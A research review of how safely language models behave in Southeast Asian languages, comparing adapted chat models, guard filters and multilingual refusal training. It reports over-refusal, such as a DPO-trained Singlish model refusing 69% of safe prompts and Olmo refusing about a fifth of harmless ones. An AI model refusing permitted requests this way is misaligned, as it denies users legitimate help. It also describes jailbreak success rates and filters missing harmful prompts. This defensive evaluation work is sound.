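Sahabat-AI, the only model made specifically for Indonesia, gave 68 unsafe answers in formal Indonesian, compared with 22 for Gemma 2. It may well have more knowledge of Indonesian culture than Gemma 2, but nearly half of the extra unsafe answers (22 of 46) came from prompts about Indonesian sensitivities. In one example, Sahabat-AI gave reasons for regarding Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition, as intellectual decline.

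Sahabat-AI was much less safe in Sundanese. It gave 174 unsafe answers, 121 of them to prompts it had handled safely in formal Indonesian. The prompts had the same meaning, so the change of language probably caused most of these extra failures. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 9.2% to 11.6%. Without results for Gemma 2 in Sundanese, it isn't clear whether Indonesian adaptation caused Sahabat-AI's weakness there or failed to fix an existing one.

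Commercial models also had uneven results. In Minangkabau, the rate was 19.2% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude 3 Haiku, the only two models tested in that language.

The judge, GPT-4o, was fairly reliable in Indonesian, agreeing with people on 92 of 100 answers in formal Indonesian and 94 of 100 in colloquial Indonesian. But it missed five of the 13 colloquial answers that people considered unsafe, so the true rates of unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian may be higher. The check didn't cover Javanese or Sundanese.

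Differences in answer length may also have affected the results. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2's answers averaged 2,154 characters, while SeaLLMs 3's averaged only 337. A longer answer has more room for a false or unverified claim. But length can't explain why Sahabat-AI did worse than Gemma 2, because Gemma 2's answers were almost twice as long. Length probably doesn't explain most of Sailor2's failures either. On prompts that asked for help with malicious acts, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers 31.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. On prompts seeking private or confidential information, the rates were 41.9% and 0%.

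### What safety training on Indonesian data changed

Azmi and colleagues used the other 2,014 prompts to make three regional models safer. GPT-4o wrote a cautious answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the models on four fifths of the prompt-answer pairs, keeping the rest for validation. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights. All the training examples were in formal Indonesian. The table gives the share of unsafe answers before and after training.

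| Language | Sailor2 | SEA-LION v3 | SeaLLMs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% → 7.0% | 11.0% → 3.4% | 7.2% → 5.8% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% → 5.8% | 14.0% → 4.2% | 9.2% → 2.8% |
| Javanese | 39.2% → 9.0% | 25.0% → 11.0% | 14.0% → 7.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% → 9.0% | 25.8% → 14.2% | – |

Every unsafe rate fell after training, and every drop was statistically significant except the one for SeaLLMs 3 in formal Indonesian. The training also worked in Javanese and Sundanese, although none of the examples were in those languages. But differences between languages remained. SEA-LION's unsafe rate was still about 11 points higher in Sundanese than in formal Indonesian, compared with 15 points before training.

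Training on about 1,600 examples was enough to make Sailor2 roughly as safe in formal Indonesian as Claude 3 Haiku. Adapting the model to the region therefore didn't make its high failure rate inevitable, and its developers could probably have prevented much of it with little extra work.

The improvement may be smaller on other prompts, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, which could favour models that had learned its style.

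After safety training, the models lost little accuracy on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sailor2 lost at most 0.9 percentage points on any test. SEA-LION lost between 0.5 and 2.8 points on each, while SeaLLMs 3 improved on three and got worse on three. But the tests don't measure whether the models refuse harmless requests, so they don't show that the models remained equally helpful. Every training example paired a harmful prompt with a cautious answer, so the models may have learned to be cautious with everything.

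### Three SEA-LION models and the models behind them

*SEA-SafeguardBench* mainly tests filters, but an appendix tests 11 chat models, including three SEA-LION models and the general models that AI Singapore built them from. Each model answered every prompt three times. Some prompts are translated from English safety tests, and others are about local subjects.

The main measure is the share of answers that a judge model rates as safe. Because roughly half of the prompts are harmless, this measure makes models look safer than a test with only harmful prompts would. If 10% of all answers are unsafe, and all of those are responses to harmful prompts, about 20% of the harmful prompts got an unsafe answer.

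Two of the three SEA-LION models were safer than their originals on the cultural prompts. The third, the 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4, was slightly less safe than Gemma 3 on both sets of cultural prompts, in English and in the regional languages. The paper nevertheless concludes that the SEA-LION models were safer than their originals on these prompts.

The same judge graded answers to the translated prompts in every language, so the safety gap with English can also be compared before and after regional adaptation. Llama 3.1 70B gave safe answers 90.9% of the time in English and 83.6% in the regional languages, a gap of 7.3 points. The SEA-LION model built on it gave safe answers 96.3% and 94.2% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap stayed at about 4 points for the Gemma 2 pair. Gemma 3 was 0.4 points safer in the regional languages than in English, while its SEA-LION version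 was 1 point less safe in them.

The adapted Llama model had a smaller safety gap than the model it was built from. Better understanding of regional languages can't fully explain this, because the adapted model was also safer in English. It may have picked up some of the safer behavior of the Gemma and Qwen chat models that generated much of its instruction data.

The grading is a weak point because Llama Guard 3, the Meta safety classifier that graded the answers to translated prompts, is less reliable in Burmese than in English. In the benchmark's own tests, its F1 score for classifying answers was 79.5 out of 100 in English but only 56.6 in Burmese. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful answers or flags safe ones, so some of the Burmese answers it accepted were probably unsafe.

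For the cultural prompts, one judge graded the English answers and another, Gemma 3 27B, graded those in regional languages, so score differences between English and the regional languages could come from the judges. On one of the cultural sets, both judges had F1 scores below 50, mostly because they missed harmful or sensitive answers. Gemma 3 also graded its own answers and those of the SEA-LION model built on it.

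The appendix also reports how often each model answered instead of refusing, which was meant to detect over-refusal. But SEA-LION v3 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same rate as one another in each of the six settings, and so do the two larger SEA-LION models. Different models are extremely unlikely to match this closely, so some of the numbers are almost certainly copying errors. The reported rates therefore can't be used to determine whether SEA-LION became safer by giving better answers or by refusing more often.

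Several of the benchmark's authors work at AI Singapore. The benchmark is now part of SEA-HELM, the public leaderboard on the SEA-LION website. The benchmark's main task is to classify prompts and answers as safe or harmful, so a good score on that task wouldn't show that a chat model refuses harmful requests.

### Comparing models from the same family

The next table shows the closest matches from the Indonesian test and the SEA-LION comparison. It gives the share of unsafe answers, so lower is better. Native speakers wrote the local prompts about subjects in their own countries.

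| Prompts | General chat model | Adapted model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | Gemma 2 9B: 4.4% | Sahabat-AI 9B: 13.6% | +9.2 |
| Formal Indonesian | Qwen2.5 7B: 15.0% | Sailor2 8B: 40.2% | +25.2 |
| Formal Indonesian | Llama 3.1 8B: 19.8% | SEA-LION v3 8B: 11.0% | −8.8 |
| Seven regional languages, translated | Gemma 2 9B: 8.2% | SEA-LION v3 9B: 9.9% | +1.7 |
| Seven regional languages, translated | Gemma 3 27B: 4.8% | SEA-LION v4 27B: 5.7% | +0.9 |
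| Seven regional languages, translated | Llama 3.1 70B: 16.4% | SEA-LION v3 70B: 5.8% | −10.6 |
| Seven regional languages, local | Gemma 2 9B: 27.9% | SEA-LION v3 9B: 18.7% | −9.2 |
| Seven regional languages, local | Gemma 3 27B: 15.3% | SEA-LION v4 27B: 16.2% | +0.9 |
| Seven regional languages, local | Llama 3.1 70B: 29.1% | SEA-LION v3 70B: 19.1% | −10.0 |

Changes of less than two points are too small to mean much, given the quality of the judges. Of the larger changes, four are improvements and two are losses. All four improvements are in SEA-LION models, so they may reflect AI Singapore's methods more than regional adaptation in general.

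One of the four is also uncertain. Azmi and colleagues call their SEA-LION model "8B" in the text and identify it as the Llama version in their list of models, but they label it "9B", the size of the Gemma version, in their results table. The Llama version is more likely, because the list gives its exact name. If they tested the Gemma version, it should be compared with Gemma 2, and the 8.8-point improvement would become a 6.6-point loss.

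Whether adaptation makes a model safer seems to depend on how safe the general model already was. Llama 3.1 had the highest unsafe rate of the general models on all three sets of prompts, and its adapted versions were safer on all three. Gemma 3 had little room to improve and stayed about the same after adaptation. Gemma 2 was very safe in formal Indonesian, but Sahabat-AI, which was built from it, was much less safe. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it was only moderately safe and Sailor2, which was built from it, was still far less safe.

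The comparison with Sailor2 also shows why these changes don't measure the effect of regional training alone. Sailor2 started from a base model, so it had no refusal training for the Southeast Asian text to erase. The 25-point difference more likely means that Sailor2's developers did much less safety training than Alibaba did for the Qwen2.5 chat model. For a company choosing between the two chat models, the difference matters whatever its cause. The two models' sizes also don't match exactly, because Sailor2's developers added layers to the original model.

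Sahabat-AI was adapted twice, because its developers built it on SEA-LION's version of Gemma. That version was only slightly less safe than Gemma 2 on translated prompts, which suggests that much of Sahabat-AI's loss of safety happened during its later Indonesian training. The evidence is indirect, because the two models were evaluated with different tests.

SeaLLMs 3 had the best safety record of the regional models, but it is missing from the table because neither test included Qwen2, the model it was built from. Its unsafe rate in formal Indonesian was half that of Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen2.5 is a later model with different training. These tests therefore reveal less about the effect of adaptation for SeaLLMs 3 than for the other regional models.

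A developer can't judge an adapted model's safety by the model it came from. Sahabat-AI derives from the model with the lowest unsafe rate in the Indonesian test, yet in formal Indonesian it was less safe than two of the three Southeast Asian models. The developer can't rely on the organisation behind a model either, since SEA-LION's results varied with the model that AI Singapore started from. The developer would have to test the exact version it plans to use, in each language its customers write in, with both harmful and harmless requests.

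## Can filters catch what refusal training misses?

Filters catch many of the harmful requests that a chat model would otherwise answer, but most filters are weakest in the same languages where refusal training is weakest. The best recent filter for Southeast Asia is almost as accurate in Burmese and Tamil as it is in English, though it also blocks some harmless requests.

A company can put a filter around a chat model without retraining it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter. Without the filter, 14.6% of the model's answers were unsafe. When the filter blocked every prompt it classified as harmful, the share fell to 5.0%. The share of prompts the model answered also fell, from 82% to 62%, but some of that drop is desirable because roughly half of the prompts were harmful.

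When the researchers imitated a perfect filter by replacing its decisions with the annotators' labels, the unsafe share fell only to 4.4%, probably because a model can give an unsafe answer to a harmless prompt. Adding a warning to suspicious prompts instead of blocking them left 8.6% of answers unsafe but let the model answer 69% of the prompts. Llama Guard 3 also graded answers elsewhere in the benchmark. If it graded these too, it could have missed the same harms as both filter and grader, making the filter look better than it is.

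### From a score to a decision

Most guard models are language models, and their score for a text is the probability, from 0 to 1, that they give to the label "unsafe". The company sets a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it. The table shows invented scores for five prompts.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score in English | Score in Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.40 |
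| 2 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | No | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags prompts 1, 2 and 3 in English. Two of the three are harmful, so its precision is 67%. It has found two of the three harmful prompts, so its recall is also 67%. Its false alarm rate is 50%, because it has flagged one of the two harmless prompts. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

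F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

In English, the filter's F1 is 67 out of 100. In Burmese it flags nothing, so its recall and F1 are both zero. It still ranks the prompts in the same order as in English, though. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would catch all three harmful Burmese prompts with one false alarm, for an F1 of 86.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the filter ranks prompts, regardless of the threshold. One way to calculate it is to lower the threshold gradually, note the precision each time the filter catches another harmful prompt, and average the results. In the example, the precision is 100% after the first, 100% after the second and 75% after the third, which averages to 92% in both languages. A random ranking would score about 60%, because that is the share of prompts that are harmful. How good a given area is therefore depends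 on the share of harmful prompts in the test.

Many developers set a filter's threshold at 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma peaked at about 0.1. A company could improve either filter considerably just by changing the threshold, provided it had labelled examples in the right language to test thresholds on.

### How much accuracy filters lose outside English

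The benchmark has 21,640 samples (13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers) in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They come in three subsets. The general subset takes prompts and answers from three English safety datasets, which annotators translated with the help of Google's software. For the "in-the-wild" subset, native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each of 1,338 local topics. The "content generation" subset is based on lists of things people shouldn't do in each country, and its prompts request articles, posts or instructions that encourage them.

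The researchers tested more than 20 filters, including general chat models instructed to act as filters. On average, the area under the curve was 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English, for both prompts and answers. Tamil and Burmese had the worst results.

The average doesn't show that filters sometimes failed completely. OpenAI Moderation, a commercial filter, had an F1 score of 68.1 for general prompts in English, 21.4 in Tamil and 0.0 in Burmese. These scores and its false alarm rates imply that it found about 54% of the harmful prompts in English and 12% in Tamil. In Burmese it flagged none of the 600 prompts, 349 of which were harmful.

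A lower threshold might help in Tamil but not in Burmese. In Tamil, the filter's area under the curve was 71.3, well above the 58.2 expected from a random ranking. In Burmese it was 58.3, so the scores gave almost no information about which prompts were harmful. The filter's false alarm rate in Burmese was 0%, so a company that checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

### Why scores drop on cultural prompts

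Local names and places alone cause filters little difficulty. Filters did well on the in-the-wild prompts, where the harmful intent is usually clear. But their average area under the curve was about 36 points lower on the content generation prompts than on general prompts, in English as well as the regional languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* concludes that filters don't account well enough for the region's taboos.

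The labels explain much of this drop. The main evaluation counts the contested prompts that annotators labelled "sensitive" as safe. Only 22% of the prompts therefore count as harmful, compared with 58% in the general subset, so even a random ranking would score about 36 points lower. Without the sensitive prompts, the filters' average drop shrinks to about 7 points in English and 10 in the regional languages. The filters' main problem is telling contested requests apart from harmful ones.

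People also found this difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement about prompts was 0.45 with all three labels and 0.71 with only "safe" and "harmful". Filters tended to score sensitive prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful. They rarely gave these prompts a middling score, which would have let a company send them to a human reviewer.

Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of cases in which a safe prompt received a harmful answer, but this is weak evidence that the filter misses openly dangerous answers. The evaluation counts sensitive answers as harmful, and by the benchmark's own counts, nearly all of these cases involve a sensitive prompt or answer.

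The researchers also told three general models, acting as filters, to consider the norms of the country in question. For SEA-LION v4, this raised the area under the curve for cultural prompts by 7.3 points in the regional languages and 3.5 in English. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.3's score by 2.7 points and GPT-4o's by 1.5 in the regional languages.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* attributes the difference to SEA-LION's training on regional text, which is plausible. But the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with Gemma 3, the model SEA-LION v4 was adapted from. Without the instruction, the two had almost the same score in the regional languages (64.7 and 65.3), so Gemma 3 might have improved just as much with it. The test also supplied the right country each time, which a real filter would often have to guess.

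### SEALGuard and the problem of an easy test

Three teams have built filters specifically for Southeast Asia or for Singapore. *SEALGuard* adapts the 7-billion-parameter version of SeaLLMs 3 into a filter by training a small set of added weights on 14,800 prompts in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. It is the only one of the three filters whose training covers Khmer and Lao.

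On the developers' own test, SEALGuard found 97% of the harmful prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard 3 found 49% of the harmful prompts, and 96% of those it flagged were harmful. OpenAI Moderation found 31% of the harmful prompts.

However, the test is probably much easier than real use. Its safe prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and its harmful ones come from separate safety datasets. SEALGuard trained on prompts from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise the style of each dataset. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well, which suggests the task is easy. Because the non-English prompts are all machine translations, the test doesn't show how the filter handles Lao or Khmer written by people.

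Most of SEALGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 doesn't come from handling other languages better either. Llama Guard 3 found only 59% of the ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages. It may have missed so many in English because it defines unsafe content differently or because its threshold for flagging prompts was too high. Neither of the other two teams included SEALGuard in its comparisons.

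### SEA-Guard and synthetic local data

*SEA-Guard* avoids translated safety datasets. SEA-LION v4 wrote prompts in English and the regional languages about 53 topics, such as food, festivals, scams and elections, and four models answered them. *SEA-Guard* used the resulting 870,000 samples per language to train filters with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters.

A model also labelled the data. It rated each sample ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the average became the sample's harmfulness score. A sample rated "safe-sensitive" (0.25) six times and "sensitive" (0.5) four times would score (6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.35. Scores from 0.33 to 0.66 were labelled "sensitive", so this sample would get that label.

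Native speakers then reviewed a sample of the data. They rated 79.5% as high quality and found another 12.3% correctly labelled but less well written. The remaining 8.2% had problems with both labelling and writing, and most of these were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

SEA-Guard had the best results among the dedicated filters on most parts of *SEA-SafeguardBench*. On the contested cultural prompts in regional languages, its largest version scored 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard, a strong general filter from Alibaba. But SEA-LION v4, the 27-billion-parameter model that wrote SEA-Guard's training prompts, scored 64.7 on these prompts without being trained as a filter. SEA-Guard's main advantage there may therefore be that it is smaller and cheaper to run.

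The same five researchers created the benchmark and SEA-Guard, using the same three labels for both, so results on other teams' tests are more informative. On SEALGuard's benchmark, SEA-Guard scored 96.9 in the regional languages and Qwen3Guard 94.4. On a set of English answers, SEA-Guard scored 97.3 and Qwen3Guard 97.7. SEA-Guard is therefore at least competitive outside its developers' own benchmark, although the margins are small.

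### LionGuard 2 and what local data adds

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, much smaller filter, which Singapore's government technology agency built for the country's languages and uses in its own systems. An OpenAI model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A 3.2-megabyte classifier then uses those numbers to score the text for six kinds of harm. The developers can retrain the classifier in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, and may have to if OpenAI changes the embedding model.

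The training set has only 26,207 texts. More than three quarters are comments from Singaporean forums, mostly in Singlish, and the rest are English safety data and forum comments rewritten as chatbot requests. Three language models labelled the texts, and the researchers kept only those the models agreed on.

Local data made a large difference. The filter's average F1 was 45.3 with public English datasets alone, 80.3 with Singaporean comments alone, and only slightly higher, at 81.5, with both.

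Adding machine translations of the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil lowered the Tamil score on one test from 51 to 23. After a manual review, the researchers suspect that the translations lost much of the abuse or misread its context. SEALGuard's success with translated data doesn't contradict this, because its prompts were originally in plainer English and its test used the same translation software.

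The main local test is RabakBench, a set of Singaporean texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The filter LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, ahead of the next best at 69.6. It also led in Chinese and Malay, with scores of 78.4 and 87.8, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. In Tamil it scored 66.6, behind Google's commercial filter at 73.4. OpenAI Moderation scored 7.4 in Tamil. LionGuard 2 did far better using OpenAI's embeddings, so at least one of the company's models encodes useful information about harmful Tamil text.

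The same four researchers created RabakBench, so it isn't an independent test. *SEA-SafeguardBench* also points out that RabakBench's texts come from online forums and mostly resemble messages between people rather than prompts to a chatbot.

### Results on the same prompts

The next table compares five filters on the general prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. It gives F1 scores at each filter's default threshold and the average false alarm rate over all eight languages. LionGuard 2 is designed for Singapore, so only its English, Malay and Tamil results are a fair test.

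| Filter | English | Malay | Thai | Tamil | Burmese | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.1 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.1 | 78.1 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.5 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 25% |
| LionGuard 2 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 23.9 | 39% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 88.1 | 87.2 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 29% |

SEA-Guard has the highest scores and the smallest loss in Burmese, at about 6 points. But F1 overstates the quality of filters that flag a lot. Because 58% of these prompts are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 74. LionGuard 2's score in Malay is only slightly higher, at 76.8, and it flagged 45% of the harmless Malay prompts.

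False alarms matter more in real use, where harmful requests are much rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and a filter catches 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 29%, it would also block 2,871 harmless prompts, so only 3% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. With a rate of 1%, it would block 99 harmless prompts, and almost half of the prompts it blocked would be harmful.

For ordinary users, SEA-Guard probably flags closer to 1% of harmless prompts than 29%. The harmless general prompts come from safety datasets, so many of them probably resemble harmful requests. The largest SEA-Guard flagged only about 1% of the harmless in-the-wild prompts. LionGuard 2's results are less reassuring for Tamil speakers. It flagged 5% of the harmless prompts about Singapore in English but 23% of those in Tamil, and it also missed more of the harmful prompts in Tamil.

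### Translating everything into English first

A company could instead translate every message into English and use an English filter. It would need only one filter and one threshold, and could choose the most extensively tested filter.

None of the filter studies tests this approach directly, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* allows an estimate of how well it could work. Native speakers wrote each in-the-wild prompt in both their own language and English, so a filter's English score shows roughly what it could achieve with a near-perfect translation. The table gives each filter's F1 score in the regional language, followed by its score in English.

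| Filter | Thai → English | Tamil → English | Burmese → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 18.1 → 26.4 | 3.7 → 66.2 | 0.0 → 68.8 |
| LionGuard 2 | 60.1 → 82.0 | 44.4 → 88.6 | 25.0 → 91.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.1 → 48.7 | 71.6 → 76.1 | 64.5 → 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.7 → 81.3 | 79.8 → 86.5 | 80.2 → 92.2 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 85.5 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 92.1 | 91.1 → 97.3 |

A filter that doesn't work in Burmese or Tamil could become useful if prompts are first translated well into English. SEA-Guard could gain only 3 to 6 points this way, and translation errors could easily cancel that out. It did about as well on the original Burmese prompts as Qwen3Guard and LionGuard 2 did on the English versions.

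Real translations would be worse than these, especially for slang, mixed languages and Tamil in Latin letters. Experience with LionGuard 2's training data suggests that translation can remove the abuse a filter is meant to detect. A mistranslation can also make a harmful request look harmless, as with the hot-wiring prompt in MultiJail, or make a harmless message look dangerous.

Translation doesn't supply missing cultural knowledge. Filters had trouble with the contested prompts even in English, so they could still misjudge a perfectly translated request about a local taboo. Translation also adds delay and cost to each message, and may mean sending private conversations to another company.

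For Thai, Malay, Indonesian and Vietnamese, a good multilingual filter that reads the original text is therefore the better choice. For Burmese, translation makes sense if the only alternative is a filter like OpenAI Moderation, but SEA-Guard is probably more reliable than either. A company could also run a filter on both the original and the translation and block a message if the filter flags either. This would catch more harmful messages but add false alarms.

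Translation might help most with Khmer and Lao, because few filters support them. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* leaves both languages out because its researchers couldn't find qualified annotators, and *SEA-Guard* leaves them out for lack of a benchmark. Until someone has native speakers write and label a test set, a company serving Cambodia or Laos can't know whether translating first works better than SEALGuard, or whether either works well enough.

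## How can refusal training be extended to languages with little data?

Developers can extend refusal training to languages with little data by translating safety examples, using the model's behaviour in English as a target, or adjusting only the parts of the model that affect refusals. Small models have become much safer with these methods, even in some languages with no training examples. The methods work worst in languages where the model is very weak, and training with too few harmless examples can make a model refuse ordinary requests.

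### Translating refusal examples

The simplest method is to translate harmful prompts, pair them with refusals and fine-tune the model on the result. However, a well-trained model may refuse to translate the prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this by first replacing the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled blanks. A model translates the remaining template, then fills the blanks in the new language. For example, a template asking for a post in praise of a group could be filled with the name of an extremist movement or a football club, producing a harmful prompt and a harmless one that are otherwise identical.

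The project turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages, including Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers fine-tuned several small models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts, and general instructions, then trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The table shows the models' results before and after training. The test prompts were built from a different English collection.

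| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Llama, harmless prompts refused | Olmo 3 7B, attack success | Olmo, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 14.6% → 1.7% | 6.1% → 4.8% | 24.9% → 2.3% | 4.6% → 20.0% |
| Tagalog | 8.9% → 3.1% | 10.0% → 2.3% | 22.0% → 1.5% | 1.2% → 21.9% |
| Thai | 20.2% → 1.6% | 1.0% → 6.3% | 35.9% → 3.0% | 1.7% → 26.2% |
| Vietnamese | 5.8% → 1.2% | 14.5% → 1.9% | 21.2% → 1.4% | 7.3% → 21.9% |

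Both models became much safer, but Olmo also came to refuse at least a fifth of the harmless prompts. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

Llama's low over-refusal may not hold for other kinds of prompt. On a separate English test, its refusals of supposedly harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the researchers' judge model classified about a fifth of that test's prompts as harmful. Llama also lost some general ability. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which the researchers attribute partly to the general instruction data they mixed in.

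*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 translated preference examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

### Self-Defence and data that a model writes itself

In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed a method called Self-Defence, in which the model produces nearly all of its own safety data:

1. People write a few English examples, some with unsafe requests and some with ordinary ones.
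2. The model uses these to generate more examples in English.
3. The model translates them into each target language.
4. Developers combine all the languages and fine-tune the model on them.

The researchers tried this on ChatGPT with 50 English examples, 30% of them unsafe, and their translations into nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. Training on these 500 examples cut the average unsafe rate on MultiJail from 10.2% to 4.0%. On prompts that included the English jailbreak, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%, so the model remained easy to attack deliberately.

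Increasing the share of unsafe examples made ChatGPT safer but less accurate on two general language tests. Deng and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the refusals were too brief, and suggest training on answers that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user. They didn't measure over-refusal directly. The method also relies on the model's own translations, which are likely to be worst in the languages where better safety training is most needed.

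Training small models on a stronger model's refusals carries a different risk. In the distillation experiment that made small models less safe, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* attributes the rise to ambiguous refusals from the larger model and reports that filtering them out reduced it.

### Using the English safety margin as a target

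Preference training usually depends on good examples in every language. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to rely less on translated examples by using how strongly the model already prefers safe answers in English. They measure this preference with a "reward gap":

reward gap = (average log-probability per token of the safe answer) − (average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer)

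A larger gap means that the model is more inclined towards the safe answer. The average per token prevents length from distorting the comparison, since harmful answers are often longer than refusals. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = (β × gap in the target language − gap in English)² + (change in the model's representation of the English prompt)²

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. The constant β scales the target language's gap. The second term penalises changes to the activations that English prompts produce, which protects the model's existing abilities.

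Suppose the safe and unsafe answers have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.1 in English, a gap of 1.6, and −1.4 and −1.5 in Swahili, a gap of 0.1. If β is 1, the first term is (0.1 − 1.6)², or 2.25. Training reduces this term by making the safe Swahili answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely, until the two gaps match. The gaps in this example are close to the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, which were 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili.

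Zhao and colleagues trained models on only 100 prompts, machine-translated into six languages, none of them Southeast Asian. Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after DPO training on the same data. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and conversation hardly changed, but those tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

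A later test casts doubt on the size of the improvement. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested a public MPO version of Llama with a different judge and found an average attack success rate of 3.9% across nine languages, slightly higher than the original model's 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues had counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so part of the improvement they measured may have come from replacing confused answers with clear refusals.

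MPO also needs a language in which the model is already safe. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali as the target instead of English, Llama's average attack success rate rose to 58.2%. It therefore looks like a poor choice for models that fail most often in English.

### A regional model for Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started from local text instead of translations. They trained SEA-LION v2.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, to stop producing toxic answers in Singlish. Their prompts combined comments from Singaporean forums with 21 conversational templates. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, while SEA-LION's own answers were the good examples for the safe ones.

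The study compared fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, while KTO can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. Each version was trained on 25,000 examples.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
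| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement. DPO alone made the model refuse more than two thirds of the safe prompts, mainly because its training data contained only unsafe prompts, for which refusing was always the better answer. KTO caused the same problem when Lim and colleagues left out the safe prompts. A developer who collects only harmful examples in Khmer or Malay could easily repeat this mistake.

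The paper claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but its toxicity figures show a fall of 83%. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate, which was 99.6% on unsafe prompts. At that rate, nearly all the answers still rated toxic must also have counted as refusals. The toxicity classifier may have reacted to offensive words repeated in the refusals, in which case the true reduction was larger than 83%.

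General test scores fell by about 3% on average. The test prompts came from the same forums and templates as the training data, so the model might make more mistakes in real Singlish conversations.

### Changing only part of the model

Several recent methods change only the components of a model linked to safety, to limit damage to its other abilities. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified a small set of neurons that affect refusals in many languages. Suppressing these neurons made models less safe in several lower-resource languages at once, and training them improved refusals in those languages.

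Developers can train only such neurons by setting the updates to all parameters outside them to zero. *One Anchor for All* (2026) did this using only English safety data, in models that process both images and text, and reports that the improvement carried over to other languages.

Some methods change a model without ordinary training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) directly calculates changes to a small share of the weights. According to the systematic review, in tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in eight languages, this made attacks in low-resource languages less successful and had little effect on reasoning. The review also describes Soteria, which changes the attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) that contribute most to harmful answers in a particular language.

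Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, moved layers from an English safety model into models specialised in low-resource languages. The combined models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and kept similar scores on general tests. The method could suit regional developers who have a fluent model but little safety data.

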